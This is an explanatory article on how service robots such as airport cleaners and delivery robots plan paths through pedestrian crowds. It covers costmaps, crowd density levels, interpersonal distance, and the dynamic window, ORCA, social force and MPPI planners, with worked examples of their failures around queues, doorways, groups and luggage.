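# Mobile service robots among pedestrians in crowded public spaces: how they navigate and why they fail

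## How a service robot finds its way, and what pedestrians expect of it

Mobile service robots are wheeled machines that drive themselves through places where people walk, cleaning floors, carrying goods, guiding visitors or patrolling. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes a cleaning robot filmed outside a busy toilet at a large European airport. The robot drove between a waiting couple and their luggage, so they had to grab their bags and step back, and then it stopped in front of the toilet door. It hit nobody, but people going in and out had to squeeze past it.

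Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, define a public robot as any autonomous robot on the ground that people might use or encounter only in public places. This excludes drones and factory machines. It includes driverless shuttle buses, but those mostly keep to roads, and problems with pedestrians are clearest in smaller machines: cleaning robots in stations and airports, guide robots in malls and terminals, research robots in cafeterias, and delivery and security robots on pavements.

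Most people who meet such a robot are bystanders, who come across it by chance and are not using it. They have had no training, cannot give the robot orders, and may encounter it only once, for a few seconds. They therefore base their expectations of it on their experience of walking among other people.

### The navigation software

The best-documented navigation software is Nav2, an open-source package for the Robot Operating System 2. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes each part of it. Commercial robots may run other software, and details differ, but Nav2's way of dividing the work among its parts is common.

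A service robot's navigation starts with its sensors. Encoders count the turns of the wheels and an inertial unit measures rotation. Together they give a running estimate of how far the robot has travelled and in what direction. Laser scanners, depth cameras or sonar measure the distance to the people and objects around it.

Localisation means working out where the robot is. A robot can estimate this by counting wheel turns, but small errors add up. When Macenski and colleagues drove a robot 541 metres through a commercial building, one standard estimate from the wheels and inertial unit ended up 4.25 metres off, enough to place the robot on the wrong side of a wall. The software therefore also compares the laser scan with a stored map. A common method, the particle filter, keeps a large set of candidate positions, scores each by how well the scan would fit the map from there, and draws the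 next set mostly from the high scorers. In many buildings this locates the robot to within 5 centimetres.

The map is a grid recording which parts of the floor are occupied. Typically, someone drives the robot round the building beforehand while the software builds the grid from laser scans. The grid includes walls and pillars, but it does not show that one gap in the wall is a toilet entrance and another a broom cupboard unless somebody adds that information.

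Given a destination, the route planner searches the grid for the cheapest path. One of Nav2's planners prices a step between neighbouring cells as

$$\text{step cost} = d\left(1 + w\,\frac{c}{c_{max}}\right)$$

where *d* is the length of the step, *c* the penalty on the cell, *c<sub>max</sub>* the largest possible penalty and *w* a weight that the engineer sets. With *w* at 2, a cell carrying half the maximum penalty costs as much as two free cells, so the planner will accept a somewhat longer route to stay clear of walls.

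The local planner turns the route into motion by picking a speed and a turning rate many times a second. Nav2's default local planner in 2023 sampled the speeds and turning rates that the motors could reach within the next instant, projected each combination forward as a short arc, and scored the arcs for progress, closeness to the route and distance from obstacles. It then sent the speed and turning rate of the best arc to the wheels. Some simpler local planners only follow the route, and if something blocks it, they stop until the obstacle moves or a new route arrives. That suits an aisle set aside for robots, but a robot blocked by two people chatting can be stuck until they finish.

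When the robot makes no progress, a supervising program tries to recover by clearing the record of recent obstacles, spinning the robot on the spot, backing it up or making it wait. Bystanders, who can't check the log as an engineer can, see the robot twitch for no apparent reason.

The emergency stop operates beneath the planners. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* describes a version that takes sensor data directly, bypassing the planners and their model of the surroundings. The engineer defines zones around the robot. If more than a set number of laser points fall inside the stop zone, the robot halts until they are gone. Other settings slow the robot down or keep it at least a set number of seconds from a collision. Checking one laser scan takes about 5 milliseconds. The check ignores the robot's location, so the robot halts in a doorway just as it would in an empty hall.

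### What a costmap holds

Both planners work from a costmap, a grid of the surroundings in which each cell has a penalty for driving through it. In Nav2 the penalty is a whole number from 0 to 255, where 254 means "occupied" and 255 means "unknown". Cells usually measure 5 centimetres a side.

The software fills the grid in layers. A static layer copies the stored map. An obstacle layer adds what the sensors pick up now: it traces each laser beam across the grid, marks the cells along the beam as free, and marks the cell where the beam ended as occupied. Then an inflation layer spreads a fading penalty around every occupied cell,

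$$\text{cost} = 253\,e^{-k(d-r)}$$

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *r* the robot's radius and *k* a number that sets how quickly the penalty fades. This arrangement is still current. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) used these three layers with 5-centimetre cells, a robot radius of 0.24 metres and a cut-off for the inflation at 0.55 metres. If *k* is 5 per metre (a value picked here only for the arithmetic), the penalty falls from 253 at the robot's own radius to about 54 at the cut-off, and to nothing beyond it.

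The robot's map does not record what an obstacle is. A laser beam that ends on a trouser leg marks a cell in the same way as one that ends on concrete, and the planner treats a standing person like a pillar of the same width, with the same ring of penalties around each. But a person may walk off in a second, or step aside if they can tell where the robot is going. People also dislike a robot passing 30 centimetres away from them.

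Macenski and colleagues report that when many people are moving about, the beam-tracing method sometimes fails to clear grid cells after people have left them, so the planner steers the robot round people who are no longer there. A newer layer deals with this by letting old readings expire, usually after 10 to 30 seconds if they are out of the sensor's view.

Research systems distinguish people from furniture by adding a social cost, a penalty that keeps the robot away from people, or out of their way, beyond what avoiding contact requires. *G2-Nav* (2026) has one penalty for static obstacles and another that forms an elongated hump over each person. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) also penalizes the positions it predicts people will occupy over the next 2.4 seconds, with smaller penalties for later positions. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware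 Cost-map Tuning* (2026) adjusts the penalties according to whether a pedestrian is paying enough attention to help avoid a conflict. The standard costmap layers treat a person like a pillar, but engineers can change that if the robot can reliably tell which obstacles are people.

Places are easier in one respect, since an operator can mark them by hand. Nav2 accepts keepout zones, which the planners treat as obstacles, and zones with a speed limit. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) turns operators' plain-language instructions into such rules, and in its tests a ban on an area could be imposed, lifted and reimposed. A keepout zone would keep the robot away from the toilet door at the airport, because the door doesn't move. A café queue is harder to mark because it forms, changes shape and disperses within a quarter of an hour, and somebody would have to notice it first.

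### Crowd density

Crowd density is the number of people per square metre of floor. Station designers usually measure floor area per person instead, on a scale from A to F that originated with the American engineer John Fruin in 1971. The *DS-12 Pedestrian Flow Modelling Design Standard* (2024) from Metrolinx, Ontario's public transport agency, describes what walking is like at each level. The spacing in the table is calculated as if people stood evenly on a square grid, which real crowds never do.

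| People per m² | Floor per person | Between neighbours, centre to centre | Walking, according to Metrolinx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 m² | 1.8 m | Free movement (level A) |
| 1 | 1 m² | 1 m | Most people slowed, overtaking very difficult, some stopping and starting (level D) |
| 2 | 0.5 m² | 0.7 m | Everyone slowed, frequent changes of pace (level E) |

The letters are less dependable than the numbers. NPTEL's *Specialized Traffic Studies*, Indian teaching material on traffic engineering, puts two people per square metre in level F, with shuffling and frequent unavoidable contact, while Metrolinx puts it in level E. Averages also mislead. *Pedestrian Level of Interaction on Platform Conflict Areas by Real-scale Laboratory Experiments* points out that planners often divide the number of passengers by the area of a whole platform, and a platform that is half empty by that measure can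 still have a dense crowd at one train door. Density also changes from hour to hour. Pelikan and colleagues describe campus paths that are nearly empty during classes and fill up in bursts between them.

For a robot, the spacing between people matters most. At two people per square metre, the gap between neighbouring bodies is about 25 centimetres. Almost any service robot is wider than that and can get through only if people move aside, which they may not have the space to do. In *Proposing a Revised Pedestrian Walkway Level of Service*, Shan found that overtaking and evasive moves on a metro walkway in Shanghai became more frequent as density rose to a moderate level, then less frequent at high density, when there was no longer space for them.

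### What strangers expect when they pass

The American anthropologist Edward Hall divided the distances people keep from one another into four bands: intimate (up to about 0.45 metres), personal (0.45 to 1.2 metres), social (1.2 to 3.6 metres) and public (beyond 3.6 metres). Roboticists adopted these bands as thresholds. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) illustrates good conduct with a robot that tries to stay more than 1.2 metres from people unless the surroundings prevent it.

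Keeping out of pedestrians' personal distance is very often impossible in a crowd. A robot that passes exactly midway between two neighbours in the sparsest crowd in the table comes within 0.9 metres of each, which is already inside personal distance. At one person per square metre the distance is 0.5 metres, and at two it is 0.35 metres, which is intimate distance. The robot's own width reduces these gaps further. Pedestrians manage in such crowds because they accept closeness when it is brief and plainly unavoidable. A planner with a hard 1.2-metre rule would find no path.

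Preferred distances also differ between countries. *Preferred interpersonal distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) compared 8,943 people in 42 countries. Romanians wanted the most space from a stranger, according to The Psychologist, and people in warmer countries tended to be content with less. These preferences are for standing and chatting, so they apply only loosely to two people walking past each other, and even less to a person passing a robotic floor scrubber.

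Some expectations depend on local convention more than on distance. When two people meet head-on in a corridor, each has to choose a side, and neither side is inherently better. As Francis and colleagues observe, they avoid a collision by following the same local convention, so a robot set up for one country may need changing for another.

Pedestrians also notice who is walking together. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished "singles" from people walking as part of a "with", and Ryave and Schenkein, in their essay on the art of walking, noted that pedestrians avoid cutting through people who are walking together. They recognise a "with" from matching pace and direction, from glances and talk, and sometimes from who the people evidently are. A parent and a small child, for example, count as together even several steps apart. Luggage belongs with its owner in much the same way, which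 is why the couple outside the toilet had to rescue theirs.

People in a queue also belong together, even if they are strangers. Their positions show whose turn comes next, and a gap between two of them is not a passage. Pedestrians also don't stop in front of a doorway, even when the floor there is clear, because they can see that people need the space to go in and out. A costmap marks both the gap in the queue and the clear floor by the door as free cells, which a cleaning robot treats as floor to be mopped.

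All these rules rest on mutual adjustment: people passing each other continually make small changes of course and speed so that both help avoid a collision. Brown and colleagues stress that each change is also a signal. When a walker drifts left to avoid someone, the movement also shows which side to take, and the other person drifts the opposite way. This takes a second or two, and hardly anyone notices doing it. If a robot stops abruptly or swings back into the space a walker has just chosen, the walker has to do all the adjusting.

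How much these rules matter depends on the setting. Francis and colleagues note that the acceptable distance shrinks as a space fills up, that a robot may rightly drive slower in a daycare centre than in an office with the same layout, and that a hospital robot delivering an emergency drug has less reason to be polite than one delivering the post.

### Three standards

One might therefore set three different requirements for a robot among pedestrians, and evidence that it meets one is little help in judging whether it meets the others.

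The first expectation is that the robot hits nobody. Sensors and incident logs can be used to check this, at least for contacts that somebody records. The second is that it causes no discomfort. Francis and colleagues take comfort to mean the absence of annoyance and stress, so checking this generally means asking people or watching how they react. The third is that it doesn't disrupt others' movement. A robot disrupts movement when it blocks people so that they must wait or go round, or when it gets by only because they step aside, move bags or steer it away. Checking this requires following the bystanders' paths as closely as the robot's.

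These standards can conflict. An emergency stop helps meet the first but can violate the third if the robot halts in a doorway or if nobody can tell whether it is giving way or stuck (the halting problem). Freezing, where the robot stays put because its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, can do the same. A robot that passes quickly through a gap, 30 centimetres from the people on either side, may delay no one and still alarm them.

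The third standard should also be less strict. Pedestrians often make each other swerve and slow down, so they too would fail a rule that nobody must ever change course. A fairer standard is that the robot do its share of the adjusting. How large that share should be is partly a matter of opinion. Brown and colleagues grant that the delays at the airport were short and that the staff considered the robots a success. They still argue that the robots were not good enough, because small frustrations add up and the cleaners had to keep stepping in.

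## How planners choose a path around moving people

A robot's local planner largely determines how much of the adjusting the robot does. Most local planners for crowds use the dynamic window approach, velocity obstacles, the social force model, or model predictive path integral control. The first three date from the 1990s, but in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, a survey of 138 works, Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026) say that velocity obstacles and dynamic windows still matter in practice because they suit the modest computers on service robots. Newer systems often keep one of them as the local planner or as a fallback. Learned planners, which replace the formulas with a trained network, are a separate family.

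A simple encounter helps to compare the four. A robot drives down a corridor at 0.7 m/s, the preferred speed of the robot steered with a model of pedestrians in *Towards a Socially Acceptable Collision Avoidance for a Mobile Robot* (Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues, 2014). A person walks straight towards it at 1.3 m/s, the average preferred walking speed assumed in *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020). Their centres start 6 metres apart. Each is about 0.6 metres wide, so they touch when their centres are 0.6 metres apart. The distance between them shrinks by 2.0 metres every second, so if neither changes course, they touch after 2.7 seconds.

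### The dynamic window approach

*Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) described the method their robot RHINO used to drive at up to 0.95 m/s in populated places. Nav2's default local planner in 2023 belonged to the same family of methods.

A robot can't change speed instantly, so the planner starts by working out what the motors can reach before the next command. For a robot moving at speed *v*, with maximum acceleration *a* and a time Δ*t* between commands, the reachable speeds *v′* are

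$$v - a\,\Delta t \;\le\; v' \;\le\; v + a\,\Delta t$$

and the turning rate has a similar range. These two ranges are the dynamic window. The robot of Shiomi and colleagues could accelerate by 0.6 m/s² and had a top speed of 0.75 m/s. With ten commands a second, its window at 0.7 m/s would run from 0.64 to 0.75 m/s.

Each pair of speed and turning rate traces a circular arc on the floor. The planner measures how far the robot could follow the arc before hitting something, and discards the pair if the robot could not brake in that distance. *Dynamic Window Approach*, a page of software documentation, gives the test as

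$$v \le \sqrt{2\,b\,D}$$

where *D* is the free distance along the arc and *b* the braking deceleration. A robot that brakes at 0.6 m/s² from 0.7 m/s needs 0.41 metres.

The planner then scores whatever is left:

$$G = w_1 \cdot \text{heading} + w_2 \cdot \text{clearance} + w_3 \cdot \text{speed}$$

Heading measures how directly the arc points at the goal, and clearance measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. Changing their weights in the settings file can change the robot's path even if nothing about the people changes. Suppose driving straight on scores 1.0 for heading and 0.2 for clearance, while swerving at the same speed scores 0.85 and 0.6. With weights of 0.8 on heading and 0.1 on clearance, the robot drives straight on (0.82 against 0.74). With weights of 0.4 and 0.5, it swerves (0.64 against 0.50). Shen and colleagues identify this reliance on hand-made scoring as the method's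 main limitation.

Missura and Bennewitz point out in *Predictive Collision Avoidance for the Dynamic Window Approach* that the classic version also treats every obstacle as stationary. In the corridor, driving straight at the pedestrian therefore passes the braking test until the gap is down to 0.41 metres. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and the pedestrian covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the robot would have to start braking at a gap of 1.9 metres to be standing still when the pedestrian arrives. The clearance score will usually turn the robot before the braking test would stop it, and frequent replanning compensates for much of the delay at low speed. But the robot still tends to react late, because it responds to where the person is now.

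The obvious fix is to predict the people's motion as well as the robot's. Shiomi and colleagues used a planner that does this, the time-varying dynamic window, as a safety check. It predicts 1.5 seconds ahead, assuming that each pedestrian keeps walking at their recent velocity. In the corridor, it would detect the coming collision at a gap of 3 metres. Missura and Bennewitz represent people and other moving objects as polygons with velocities, and test 49 combinations of forward and turning acceleration against them.

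They also changed the rule that discards every arc on which the robot can't stop before a collision. In their example, a child chases a ball into the robot's path. If every arc ends in a collision, a planner that discards them all has no command left to send. Their planner instead picks the arc on which the collision comes latest, which leaves more time to brake.

A speed of zero always passes the braking test, so the test does not prevent the robot from blocking people. The speed term in the score favors moving, but no term depends on whether other people need the space the robot occupies.

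### Velocity obstacles and ORCA

In *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, Fiorini and Shiller accounted for the motion of obstacles from the start. They demonstrated their method with a car crossing freeway lanes to an exit, but the geometry is the same for a robot passing people in a corridor.

The method works with the relative velocity, which is the robot's velocity minus the pedestrian's. Shrink the robot to a point and enlarge the pedestrian by the robot's radius, which gives a disc with a radius of 0.6 metres. Now draw the two lines from the point that just touch the disc on either side. If the relative velocity points between these lines and neither party changes velocity, they will collide. The wedge between the lines is the collision cone, and its half-angle θ depends on the combined radius *r* and the distance *d*:

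$$\sin\theta = \frac{r}{d}$$

If a robot and a pedestrian both keep a constant velocity, they will collide when the robot's velocity relative to the pedestrian lies within a certain cone. Adding the pedestrian's velocity to every velocity in this cone gives the velocity obstacle, the set of robot velocities that lead to a collision. The planner takes the velocities that the motors can reach in the next instant, removes those inside any pedestrian's velocity obstacle, and picks from the rest. Since people don't keep a constant velocity, it repeats the calculation at short intervals.

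In the corridor the half-angle is 5.7 degrees, and the relative velocity of 2.0 m/s points down the middle of the cone. The smallest change that moves it to the edge is

$$|\mathbf{u}| = V\sin\theta = \frac{V\,r}{d}$$

where *V* is the closing speed. That comes to 0.2 m/s, almost all of it sideways. The change needed grows quickly if both parties put it off:

| Distance between centres | Time until contact | Half-angle of the cone | Change needed | Half of it |
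|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 2.7 s | 5.7° | 0.20 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 4 m | 1.7 s | 8.6° | 0.30 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.7 s | 17.5° | 0.60 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

At 6 metres, the robot can avoid the pedestrian entirely by turning about 16 degrees. At 2 metres, it would have to reach a sideways speed nearly as high as its normal forward speed within 0.7 seconds, which a wheeled machine with modest acceleration can't do. From that point on, the pedestrian has to do most of the avoiding.

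Fiorini and Shiller's robot makes the whole adjustment needed to avoid a collision. This works if the other party is a crate on a conveyor belt, but causes trouble if the other party is avoiding the robot in the same way. Both swerve by the full amount, leaving more room than they need, so they turn back and are on a collision course again. Shen and colleagues explain that reciprocal velocity obstacles address this oscillation by giving the two parties equal responsibility for avoiding the collision.

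Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) turns the equal split into a rule that a computer can apply very fast. Let **u** be the smallest change that takes the relative velocity out of the cone, and **n** the direction pointing outwards at that edge. A robot now moving at velocity **v**<sub>R</sub> may choose any new velocity **v** for which

$$\left(\mathbf{v} - \left(\mathbf{v}_R + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u}\right)\right)\cdot\mathbf{n} \;\ge\; 0$$

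On a plot of all possible velocities, the limit for avoiding one person is a straight line with the permitted velocities on one side. Each additional person nearby adds another line. The planner then picks the permitted velocity closest to the one the robot would have on an empty floor.

In the corridor, ORCA has the robot make 0.1 m/s of the correction by turning about 8 degrees. It leaves the other 0.1 m/s to the pedestrian, who needs to turn only about 4 degrees. The two would still graze each other, because these corrections reach only the edge of the cone, so engineers enter a larger radius than the true one. Keeping 0.45 metres between the bodies, where Hall's intimate distance ends, requires a combined radius of 1.05 metres. This raises the total correction to 0.35 m/s and the robot's half to 0.175 m/s.

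If the pedestrian is looking at a phone and does not react, the robot's 0.1 m/s correction moves it 0.3 metres to the side in the 3 seconds before they meet. Their centres would pass 0.3 metres apart, half the distance two bodies of this size need, so they would collide. In practice the robot replans. At the next step the relative velocity is still inside the cone by about 0.1 m/s, so the robot corrects for half of that, then half of the remainder. If it replans ten times a second and starts each correction from its actual velocity, it makes nearly the whole correction itself within about half a second. An inattentive pedestrian therefore causes the robot little difficulty when there is free floor beside it. If a wall or another person is in the way, the robot may not have room for the second half of the correction.

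ORCA thus contains a rigid cooperation model, which predicts that everyone, including pedestrians, always makes exactly half of the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. Missura and Bennewitz note that the method assumes constant velocities and the same controller in every participant, but pedestrians don't run ORCA. Mundane (2026), in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, objects that people often fail to yield to a robot at all. In the opposite case, which is less discussed, the pedestrian steps aside early and by the full 0.2 m/s. The relative velocity is then already at the edge of the cone, so the robot drives straight on and the pedestrian makes the whole adjustment. Some later variants described by Shen and colleagues use the other party's observed movements to estimate how much it is cooperating, instead of fixing its share at half.

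The geometry also assumes that the robot can move immediately in any direction, but a robot with two driven wheels has to turn first. Missura and Bennewitz describe the usual workaround, which is to steer a point offset from the robot's centre and enlarge the robot's effective radius to match. The robot then needs wider gaps, which are rare in crowds.

### Left or right

The example so far doesn't specify which side to pass on. In an exactly head-on meeting, the relative velocity lies in the middle of the cone, so both edges are equally far away. If the robot and the pedestrian each move to their own right, their sideways speeds add up to 0.2 m/s and they pass. If the robot moves to its right and the pedestrian to their left, as two people meeting in a corridor sometimes do, both head for the same wall. Their sideways speeds then cancel in the relative velocity, so they stay on a collision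 course.

Exact symmetry is rare. Suppose the pedestrian is 5 centimetres to the left of the robot's line. Passing on the right takes a correction of about 0.18 m/s and passing on the left about 0.22 m/s, so a planner looking for the smallest correction goes right. It would do so even in a country where people keep left, and a pedestrian following that convention may well step into the robot's new path.

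Planners that use velocity obstacles can include such a preference. Fiorini and Shiller group the permitted velocities by whether they take the robot in front of the moving obstacle, behind it or away from it, and an engineer can rank these groups. For a person crossing the robot's path, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues favour passing behind, because people walk more slowly when they have less space in front of them, and a robot that passes behind takes none of that space. For head-on meetings, the engineer can add a penalty for passing on one side of each approaching person. In a keep-right country, the penalty belongs on the person's right, so that the robot prefers to pass on their left. A small penalty is enough, since the two options differ by only about 0.03 m/s in the example. The choice of side has to match local habit. Shiomi and colleagues cite work showing that Japanese pedestrians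 tend to avoid others on the left and overtake on the right.

### The social force model

In *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, Helbing and Molnár proposed describing a walker's movement as if forces acted on the walker. One force accelerates the walker towards the velocity they want, others keep them away from people and walls, and another draws them towards things that attract them. Helbing and Molnár stress that these forces represent the walker's own motivation and aren't literally exerted by anyone. Researchers use the model to simulate crowds. They can also use it to steer a robot, by calculating how a pedestrian in the robot's place would accelerate and converting that acceleration into wheel commands.

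In the form that Shiomi and colleagues give, a walker with velocity **v** and preferred velocity **v**<sub>0</sub> accelerates by

$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_0-\mathbf{v}}{\tau} + \sum_j A\,e^{-d_j/B}\,\mathbf{n}_j$$

The first term pulls the walker back to the preferred velocity, and does so faster when the relaxation time τ is short. The sum adds a push from every other person *j*, where *d<sub>j</sub>* is the distance to that person and **n**<sub>j</sub> points away from them. *A* sets the strength of the push, and *B* sets how fast it fades with distance. Every extra *B* metres cuts the push to 37 percent of its previous value.

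This simple version works well for dense crowds leaving a building, according to Shiomi and colleagues, but poorly at the lower densities of a shopping mall, because it ignores where people are heading. Two people walking side by side repel each other as strongly as two about to collide. They therefore used a version that first works out when the two will be closest if both keep their velocity, and how far apart they will be then. With *t* for the time until that moment and *d′* for the predicted distance, the push becomes

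$$\mathbf{f} = A\,\frac{v}{t}\,e^{-d'/B}\,\mathbf{n}'$$

where *v* is the walker's speed and **n′** the direction away from the other person at the moment of closest approach. In an experiment with eight people whose paths all crossed in the middle of a room, this version reproduced the walkers' positions with an average error of 30 centimetres, against 55 for the simple one.

To find *A* and *B* for a robot, Shiomi and colleagues had 14 people each walk towards it nine times in a mall corridor. The robot drove straight at them at 0.7 m/s, and they knew that it would not turn. The best fit was an *A* of 0.62 and a *B* of 1.07 metres, compared with 1.13 and 0.71 metres between people. People reacted less strongly to the robot than to each other at very close range, but they reacted to it from further away. At about one metre, the two reactions were nearly equal. The team then raised both values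 by half for the robot's own controller, because the robot accelerates slowly and cannot step sideways, and would otherwise lag behind the model's path. They later tried the robot among ordinary visitors to the mall.

With those raised values (0.93 and 1.61), the corridor example gives a definite answer if the two are slightly out of line. If they would miss each other by 10 centimetres, the predicted meeting is 3 seconds away and the push on the robot is about 0.2 m/s², directly sideways. Without the first term, which pulls the robot back towards its straight course, that push would give it the sideways speed it needs in about a second. As the meeting gets closer, *t* shrinks and the push grows.

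When a robot and a person meet exactly head-on, the formula fails because the predicted distance is zero and **n′** has no direction. In the simple version, the push points straight back down the corridor, so it slows the robot without steering it aside. The robot may stop where the push from the person balances the pull of the goal. Shen and colleagues call such places local minima and consider them the main weakness of planners that add up attraction and repulsion.

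Using the fitted numbers also means assuming that people will behave as they did when the data were collected, in Japan, with one person at a time meeting a robot of roughly human size head-on. Shiomi and colleagues note that the model leaves out the side on which people pass, who has priority, groups, and people who walk up to the robot out of curiosity. The model also did not guarantee safety, so they ran every command through the time-varying dynamic window before sending it to the wheels.

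### Model predictive path integral control

The most recent of the four methods, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), was first used in off-road driving. Like the dynamic window approach, it samples many possible movements and scores them. But it samples whole sequences of commands, so a candidate can swerve, straighten out and speed up again. It also blends the candidates instead of picking the best one.

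The planner begins with the plan left over from the previous round. It makes several hundred copies, adds random changes to the speed and turning rate at every step of each copy, and calculates where each would take the robot. Then it gives every trajectory *k* a total cost *S<sub>k</sub>* and a weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-(S_k - S_{min})/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-(S_j - S_{min})/\lambda}}$$

*S<sub>min</sub>* is the lowest cost in the batch. The new plan is the weighted average of all the command sequences. In *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025), the robot carries out only the first command of this plan, then repeats the whole procedure.

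The setting λ controls how strongly the average favors low-cost trajectories. If three trajectories have costs of 10, 11 and 15, a λ of 1 gives them 73, 27 and 0.5 percent of the weight, so the worst one hardly counts. A λ of 10 gives them 40, 36 and 24 percent, so the worst one noticeably affects the result.

Mundane's planner samples 512 trajectories of 40 steps, each a tenth of a second long, so it looks 4 seconds ahead. In the corridor, these trajectories include the encounter with the pedestrian from the start, while those of a planner that looks 1.5 seconds ahead do not include it until the two are much closer. A longer horizon lets the robot make a small turn early, which gives the pedestrian time to see which side it is taking. However, predictions get worse with each second ahead, especially for people who are about to stop or turn.

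When a robot and a pedestrian meet head-on, swerving left and swerving right score equally well. If the batch contains equally many of each, averaging them cancels the swerves, and the resulting plan leads straight at the pedestrian. Random samples seldom balance exactly, though, and once one side outweighs the other, the next round starts from a plan that already leans that way. The robot therefore ends up passing on one side, but which side is random unless the cost function includes a passing convention.

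In MPPI, all assumptions about how people move come from the prediction method the engineer plugs in. Mundane predicts that people will keep their current speed along a straight line or a circle, whatever the robot does. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* uses a spread of possible positions and penalises trajectories by their risk of collision. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) makes the predictions depend on the robot's own plan, so the planner can include a model of cooperation. In the corridor, a planner that predicts the pedestrian will walk straight on whatever the robot does will make the whole correction itself.

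### Adding a social cost

A robot can avoid contact and still pass uncomfortably close to people, so engineers add a social cost to the score. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) added two kinds of social cost to both the dynamic window approach and MPPI. In their laboratory runs, both kinds generally improved on the planners without a social cost.

One kind is a Gaussian, a smooth hump of penalty over each person. Mundane's version for MPPI is

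$$C = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{x}{\sigma_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y}{\sigma_y}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

where *x* is the robot's distance ahead of or behind the person and *y* its distance to the side. The sideways spread σ<sub>y</sub> is 0.6 metres. The spread σ<sub>x</sub> is 0.5 metres behind the person, and in front it is 1.2 metres plus half a metre for every metre per second of walking speed. For a pedestrian at 1.3 m/s the forward spread is 1.85 metres. A robot one metre in front of this person pays 86 percent of the maximum penalty, one metre to the side 25 percent, and one metre behind 14 percent.

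The planner adds these penalties up over all people and over all 40 steps, using each person's predicted position at each step. It multiplies the sum by a weight *w* and adds it to the other costs:

$$S = S_{goal} + S_{path} + w\,S_{social}$$

In the corridor, the Gaussian makes the robot swerve further than a velocity obstacle would. The velocity obstacle only requires the centres of the robot and the pedestrian to pass at least 0.6 metres apart. Under the Gaussian, the penalty at that distance is still 61 percent of its maximum as the robot draws level with the pedestrian, and at 1.2 metres it is 14 percent. The robot therefore keeps moving outwards until the longer detour outweighs the reduction in penalty.

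Trepella and colleagues write their Gaussian into the costmap, which raises the penalty on the cells in front of each person. Arcs that cut across someone's path pass through these cells and score worse, so the dynamic window planner needs no new formula.

Their other addition uses the social force model as a price list. For each candidate trajectory, the planner calculates the social forces between the robot and the people around it at every step and adds up their sizes:

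$$S_{social} = \sum_t\Big(|\mathbf{F}_{R}(t)| + \sum_j|\mathbf{F}_{R\to j}(t)|\Big)$$

In the model, **F**<sub>R</sub> is the force that people exert on the robot, and **F**<sub>R→j</sub> is the force that the robot exerts on person *j*. The total is called social work. The second part penalizes the robot for making others move, which is close to the standard that a robot should not disrupt people's movement. But the penalty depends on the push that the model predicts, so a pedestrian who has to stop and pull a child out of the way adds no more to the penalty than one who drifts aside without noticing.

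Neither addition is a safety rule. Mundane says that the Gaussian penalizes a trajectory without forbidding it, so it can't guarantee that the robot avoids a collision. The Gaussian's weight is also a matter of judgement. Mundane sets it at a million and the weight for getting closer to the goal at a thousand. With these weights, when the Gaussians around a crowd cover most of the floor, few trajectories have a low total penalty, and the one with the lowest is often to stay put. Lowering the Gaussian's weight gets the robot moving again, but closer to people.

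### Queues, doorways, companions and luggage

All these formulas use much the same inputs: positions, velocities, sizes, and sometimes the direction a person is moving. But several of the rules pedestrians follow depend on other things.

Suppose two friends are walking abreast towards the robot, 1.5 metres apart, and the robot is heading for the midpoint between them. At a distance of 6 metres, each friend is about 7 degrees off the robot's line, while the half-angle of each collision cone is still 5.7 degrees. The robot's course lies outside both cones, so a planner based on velocity obstacles, including ORCA, makes no correction and drives between the friends with 15 centimetres to spare on either side. Treating the pair as one wide obstacle would solve this, because the combined radius would be 1.35 metres and the total correction 0.45 m/s. The formula works as well for a group as for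 a single person, provided that another part of the software has recognised the group.

A Gaussian penalty does better with these two friends, but only because they are standing close together. Midway between them, the penalties around each person add up to 92 percent of the maximum for one person, enough to make the robot go around them if there is room. Midway between a parent and a small child 2.4 metres apart, the sum is only 27 percent. Because the penalty doesn't depend on who belongs together, the robot will avoid passing between two strangers standing close together, who would not have minded much, but will separate the child from the parent.

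Queues raise the same difficulty, and the people in them are also standing still. Mundane's formula takes the direction a person faces from the direction they are walking, so it treats all sides of someone standing in line the same. In the social force model, the pushes from two neighbours in the queue point in opposite directions and cancel at the midpoint between them. They hold the robot back a little as it approaches the line, then help it through once it is past the middle. A dynamic window planner checks whether the arc is free and the robot can stop, and a gap in a queue may well meet both conditions. Any of the four methods could keep the robot out if the software marked the whole queue as a wall, but the software would first have to distinguish a queue from a row of people who happen to be standing near each other.

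Luggage causes problems even for planners that otherwise steer considerately around people. Passing behind a walking person is usually considerate, and Mundane's penalty favors it, but people often pull suitcases behind them. A laser scanner may detect the suitcase as a small separate obstacle. The robot then avoids the person and the suitcase individually and may steer for the space between them, where the handle is. Bags on the floor beside a waiting couple look like any other low obstacles, and the formulas have no term for ownership.

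A planner has no position or velocity for someone who will come out of a toilet in ten seconds, so no collision cone, repulsive force or Gaussian penalty keeps the robot away from the door, even if the planner looks 4 seconds ahead. The robot may already be standing there when the door opens, and a stationary robot always passes the dynamic window's braking test. To keep the doorway clear, the planner would need a keepout zone drawn by an operator, a prediction of where people are likely to appear, or a penalty for stopping where people usually walk.

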